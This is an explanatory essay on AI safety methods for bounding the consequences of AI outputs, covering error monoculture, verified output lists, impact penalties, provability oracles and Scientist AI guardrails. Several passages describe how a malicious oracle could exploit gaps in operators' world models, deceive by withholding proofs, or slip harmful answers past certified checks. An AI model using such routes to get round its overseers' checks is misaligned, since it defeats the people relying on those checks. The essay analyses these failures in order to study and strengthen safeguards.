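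Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events from a forecasting website whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Spiro detected no influence from the models on human forecasts on the same website after ChatGPT launched, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

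The 0.77 should be interpreted with care because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 50% will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we include. If some questions are hard, many models will get them wrong without copying one another. But when a million people receive the same wrong answer, the effect on the bank is the same whatever the cause.

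Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much correlation matters. Let N AI traders each make errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two traders. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. When the traders' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and a large crowd is very accurate, but when every trader copies the same answer, ρ is 1 and a million traders are no better than one. In an experiment with seven language models, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for a crowd of any size. The average of even a very large crowd of such models is therefore about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

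Agreement among models is useful when they are right. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to a share's true value as AI traders replaced traders who acted at random. They then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. But an attacker could also write such commentary, and would need to write it only once.

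Using different models may not prevent this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the agents also need separate environments, so that they don't all respond to the same events and to one another. It also reports some reassuring evidence from Hansen and Lee, who used language models to repeat a classic experiment on herding. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human finance professionals. They were less likely to copy others, but this wouldn't protect them from false information that they had all received directly.

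Responses to the same message can also cancel out. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three families of small language models. Rewording an announcement about raising money changed which families traded, but their reactions offset one another, so sales exceeded purchases by 29 under one wording and 26 under the other. Adding an explanation to an announcement of layoffs, however, changed the balance of orders from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales, mainly because one family, which only bought, became over five times as likely to trade. Counting the models in use or the bits in the announcements would not have distinguished the two cases.

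A model used in hiring may output only "recommend" or "reject". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied screening models from pymetrics and found 42 that each served several employers. If one of these models rejects an applicant for one employer, any other employer that uses it automatically rejects them too, so a single bit can decide several applications. But in a simulation in the same paper, each applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model, so the harm depended on where people applied.

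Employers may choose the same model even if it makes them collectively worse off. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the decision-makers share its failures.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of the applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

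It is less clear that applicants are worse off overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that a single shared algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out entirely. An employer with one vacancy still hires one person, whichever model it uses. When Kim and colleagues added this constraint, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better if every employer used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. However, employers were less likely to hire the best candidates.

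## Limiting consequences directly

The same one-bit verdict can deny an interview to one applicant or to thousands, so operators who want to limit an output's effects have to specify which results are acceptable and verify that no permitted output leads to any other result. A short list of permitted outputs makes this much easier, which is probably the best reason to have one.

### Checking every permitted output

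Suppose the operators of an oracle can bear a loss of at most c. For each answer y on the list, and for all the circumstances u in which the oracle might give it, they work out the loss L(y, u) and check that

L(y, u) ≤ c.

If every answer passes the check, the loss stays within c regardless of the oracle's goals or knowledge. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the operators' estimate of L is the world model, the limit c is the safety specification, and the check is the verifier.

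As with the low-bandwidth oracle, a short list matters because each answer takes work to check. If an engineer needs an hour to check each answer, a one-bit list takes two hours, a ten-bit list about six months of full-time work, and a 20-bit list more than 500 years.

A short list also avoids an obstacle from the theory of computation. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some precisely defined policies no such algorithm exists, and a program that blocks every forbidden output must then also block infinitely many permissible ones. For a finite list an algorithm always exists, because it can be a table that gives a verdict for each answer, although someone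 still has to fill in the table correctly.

Checking only the average loss after each answer gives a weaker guarantee. With the two dams, each answer leads to an average loss of $50 million, so both answers would pass a limit of that size, but an oracle that knows which dam is about to burst can double the loss. The 2^k bound still applies if losses are never negative, so an oracle with N possible answers can raise the expected loss to at most N × c.

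### Variables missing from the model

A check covers only the effects that the world model includes. Suppose a water company that disinfects its supply with chlorine asks an oracle whether to switch to chloramine. Its engineers model how many people would fall ill from infection with each disinfectant, and they will accept up to 150 illnesses a year. They expect 100 after a "no" and 60 after a "yes", so both answers pass.

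The engineers' proof contains no mistakes, but the model it relies on leaves out the city's old lead pipes. In the homes of 50,000 customers, a mineral coating inside these pipes keeps lead out of the water, and the new disinfectant breaks the coating down. If 2% of these customers fall ill, a "yes" leads to 1,060 illnesses, about seven times the limit.

A tighter bit limit can't help, since the answer already carries only one bit. The check may even help a malicious oracle that knows about the pipes, because the engineers have certified the harmful answer and will act on it without hesitating.

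We can write the loss after each answer as m(y) + h(y), where m is the part included in the model and h is the part left out. The check limits m(y) for every answer on the list but does not limit h(y). An oracle that maximises harm will therefore favour answers with a large h, which are the ones the engineers understand least.

One way to allow for mistakes in a model is to use several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If even the theory that predicts the most harm from an action predicts little, the true risk must be low too.

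Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues look for the theory τ that maximizes

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ),

where D is the data and x is the proposed action. They prove that with enough independent observations, this cautious theory predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. An AI could then reject any action for which the cautious prediction is too high.

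The proof assumes that the correct theory has some prior weight, meaning that somebody on the committee is right. If no member has thought of lead pipes, even the most pessimistic prediction will be too low. More data may not fix this. When the correct theory is missing, the committee's beliefs settle on the theories closest to it in relative entropy, and rare events barely affect that distance. A theory that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, when it is really one in a million, differs from the truth by less than 0.00001 bits per observation.

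### Penalties for impact

Since nobody can list every harmful effect in advance, another approach is to discourage effects in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal

U = u − μR,

where u measures its success at a task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that success can't compensate for an arbitrarily large impact. An AI with the task of filtering spam would then have a reason not to shut down the internet, which would also get rid of the spam. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as getting the AI to do its task and nothing else, and call a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

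Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact against a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. They then describe the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices in Shanghai and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. If V is a complete set of values for these quantities, one version of the penalty is

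R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

The penalty compares probabilities, so it ignores effects that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as a high impact, because many other trivial events could have swung such a close election.

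Taken literally, the formula also barely penalizes some effects that the AI could foresee. Suppose there are 1,000 quantities that each behave like an independent coin toss, and one of them records whether a dam bursts. Every complete set of values has a probability of 2^−1000. If the AI makes sure that the dam bursts, half of these sets become twice as likely and the other half become impossible, so each probability changes by only 2^−1000. The AI has raised the chance that the dam bursts from 50% to 100% with almost no penalty.

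Comparing each quantity separately would solve this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that "softer" versions of the formula could work. But the penalty would then be the same whether the AI had determined what happens to the dam or how an actual coin lands. To distinguish them, the penalty would need a measure of how much each quantity matters.

Another of their penalties includes such a measure. It takes a large collection of utility functions, each of which assigns values to outcomes, and finds the largest difference the AI makes to the expected value of any of them. This is much closer to causal effect size. The designers have to ensure the collection covers what people care about, and also choose a scale for each function, since doubling all its values would double the penalty.

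Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in **attainable utility preservation**, which penalizes an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could pursue an extra goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. In outline, the penalty for an action is the average change over n such goals,

(1/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

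multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the agent's ordinary reward.

This penalty discourages an agent from gathering power, since power helps with most goals. But it depends on the agent's own abilities, much as empowerment does. If an oracle's answer causes a valley to flood without changing how well the oracle could pursue any of the goals on the list, the penalty is zero.

The two approaches use different baselines, and each can go wrong. One example from a forum discussion of impact penalties is an oracle whose answer incidentally leads a researcher to break up with their partner. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the oracle never ran, the oracle has a reason to reunite the couple, even by extreme means. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as Turner's penalty does, removes this motive, but then the agent is not penalized for doing nothing while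 its earlier mistakes cause more damage.

### When the answer is the effect

An oracle is useful only if its answers change something. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even news that an AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy or later AI development. A penalty large enough to prevent every important effect would therefore stop the oracle from answering.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if operators start with a very large μ and reduce it until the AI does something useful, the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose it has a modest plan with u = 0.5 and R = 10, and a drastic plan with u = 1 and R = 15. Doing nothing scores 0. The drastic plan becomes better than doing nothing once μ falls below 1/15, or about 0.067. At that point the modest plan still scores about −0.17, so the AI chooses the drastic one. Reducing μ further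 doesn't help, because the drastic plan still scores higher than the modest one.

They also consider exempting the AI's message from the penalty. If O is the message, the penalty compares a world in which the AI sent O with one in which a random message generator happened to send the same thing:

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not X, O)|.

This approach penalizes the AI for affecting the world by any route except its message. Armstrong and Levinstein call the message an "unsafe output channel" because the penalty does not make its contents safe. A perfectly boxed oracle can affect the world only through its answer, so the penalty would never apply to it.

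A more promising version exempts a particular result instead of the message. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its operators announce a success if that stock beats all the others. A random recommendation would succeed one time in 1,000. The penalty compares the world in which the AI's recommendation succeeds with one in which a random recommendation succeeds.

Unlike the reward for the low-bandwidth oracle, this would discourage an answer that succeeds by bankrupting every other company. A lucky guess rarely coincides with mass bankruptcy, so the penalty would be large, provided that R gives enough weight to bankruptcies. The method works best when success without the AI is reasonably likely. If such success is very unlikely, a world where it happens is already strange, and resembling that world does not guarantee safety.

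Outputs that each count as low impact can have a large effect together. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob, that help to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and evaluates its impact only for the case where Bob is switched off. The laser would then miss, so the coordinate counts as low impact. Bob supplies the other coordinate and likewise assumes that Alice is off. Both are in fact switched on, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

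They present this as a way to get a large benefit from AIs that each avoid having an impact. But a person who asked for different coordinates could use the same arrangement to hit a city. They also acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs might have a large impact that none of them intended. Making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence would address that problem, but they describe this as a patch that doesn't prove there are no other problems.

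### Does a cap on effects also cap benefits?

The difficulty goes beyond any particular formula. The following argument applies to any measure of an effect's size that doesn't depend on whether the effect is good or bad.

1. The benefit of an answer is how much better things turn out than if the oracle had said nothing.
2. The size of an answer's effect, compared with silence, is how much things change for better or worse.
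3. An answer's benefit therefore can't exceed the size of its effect.
4. So a cap on the size of effects is also a cap on benefits.

The argument is valid as long as we measure benefits and effects on the same scale. If honest advice about the dams saves $50 million on average, a cap of $10 million rules it out. A cap of $50 million allows it, but also allows dishonest advice that costs $50 million.

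However, operators could allow any improvement and cap only how much worse things may get. They would then have to specify what counts as worse, which a general penalty for impact was supposed to avoid. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that we really want low *negative* impact. They observe that we can't define all the negative impacts in advance, but often have a clear idea of the particular benefit we want.

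Operators can also respond to answers in a way that keeps losses small. Suppose they have forgotten the six-digit combination to a vault that contains $1 million, and they ask an oracle for it. They can try the oracle's answer on the vault, which recovers the money if the answer is right and wastes only a minute if it is wrong.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an oracle can misuse at least as much influence as its honest answers are worth. The oracle decides whether the operators recover $1 million, but it can misuse this influence only by leaving their situation unchanged.

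The test must cover everything that could go wrong, so an answer is easy to check only if someone has an easy test for its harms as well as its benefits. Trying the combination shows whether it opens the vault, but not whether opening the vault sets off a bomb. A month-long drug trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure without revealing that it damages the liver after ten years.

Making decisions reversible also limits losses without limiting gains. Suppose a city asks an oracle to recommend a new bus timetable, tries it for a week, and keeps it only if it works better than the old one. A timetable that loses $50,000 a week would cost the city $50,000 in total, while one that saves $50,000 a week would save $26 million over ten years.

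This protection works only if the harm appears during the trial and the city can go back. If the city has already sold the old buses, it can't easily reverse the decision. A malicious oracle could recommend a timetable that works well for a week but wears out the engines in a year.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's **provability oracle** takes the idea of an easy-to-run test to an extreme. The operators write down a theorem and the AI tries to prove it. A small trusted program checks the proof and reports only whether it is valid. Nobody reads the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone.

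The checker makes the answer more reliable than an ordinary "yes" of the same length. If the checker works, the AI can't get it to approve a false theorem, however intelligent or malicious the AI is. The AI can still withhold a proof, so the operators should treat "no valid proof" as no information. If they treat it as evidence that the theorem is false, the AI can deceive them by withholding a proof of a true theorem.

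The oracle's answers can still have large effects, because true answers can be dangerous. Some encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. Someone who wanted to break it could ask the oracle to prove which half of the possible range contains the smaller factor, and then repeat the question for that half. About 1,000 correct one-bit answers, each with an approved proof, would be enough to find the factor.

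Mathematics alone also can't establish what is true of the physical world. Nobody can prove that an actual dam will hold, only that a dam with certain properties would hold under certain loads. If the government acts on the proof, it is also assuming that the real dam and its loads match the model. The water company could have proved that its model predicted only 60 illnesses, and the lead would still have entered the water.

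### Guardrails that allow or block

Most questions about consequences have no such proof, so some approaches rely on estimated probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes **Scientist AI**, a system that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that checks the outputs of other AIs.

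Acting as a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If the probability exceeded a threshold, the guardrail would block the action. A second copy of Scientist AI could check the first copy's answers in the same way and, for instance, withhold an election forecast that would influence the election.

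The safety of this one-bit verdict depends on the prediction behind it. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to determine whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, particularly if the AI it checks hides its goals.

A single threshold for the probability of harm also has odd results. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would allow a 0.5% chance of ten million deaths as readily as a 0.5% chance of ten. Its designers would need to define these as separate harms and give the larger one a much lower threshold. The same guardrail might block an operation with a 10% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient has a 30% chance of dying without the operation.

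Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with the second problem by measuring what the output changes. Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified, c the context, and Q the probability that the system predicts. For each answer, the guardrail calculates

logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), also known as the log-odds. It withholds the answer if the increase is at least α. The operation passes this test, because it lowers the patient's chance of dying.

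This is an explicit estimate of a causal effect, with silence as the baseline. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and note that other situations need a separate analysis. Advice about the dams is one such situation, because silence forces the government to guess. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* makes the related point that a guardrail that blocks every unsafe output can still create risks through what it excludes.

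The same log-odds threshold also permits very different increases in risk. If α is 0.7, an answer may roughly double the odds of harm. This could raise the probability from one in a million to two in a million, or from 40% to 57%.

The increases can accumulate over many answers. With α at 0.01, each answer may raise the odds of harm by up to about 1%. If 1,000 answers each raised them by nearly that much, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the effect of the whole series. They suggest dividing that limit among the individual answers, but this would first require establishing how the effects of those answers combine.

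### The safety case in 2026

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments are providing C$300 million, partly to expand the research team and pay for computing power. The 2026 paper's supporters include ARIA, the British research agency whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the kind of guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues described.

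The paper's main theorem is about the system that makes the predictions. Bengio and colleagues call it dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group randomly initialized predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its predictions.

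LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show that C and R are small. The paper argues that they should be, but says that nobody can compute either directly in practice. It reports no experiments on a working Scientist AI and leaves empirical testing to future work.

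The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, it wouldn't cover the harm if Scientist AI approved the new disinfectant because its data contained nothing about lead pipes. It doesn't cover harm from people who deliberately misuse accurate predictions either.

The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many wrong predictions that fit together. In one example, Scientist AI acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users requires 100 wrong verdicts for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that would make all of them is

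0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be far higher, up to one in 100 if a single false belief about which remarks are harmless produced all 10,000 mistakes.

The number of mistakes needed to cause harm matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many wrong predictions or very large errors. If a disaster takes only one wrong approval, and a modest error is enough to produce that approval, the same rough calculation gives one dangerous predictor in 100.
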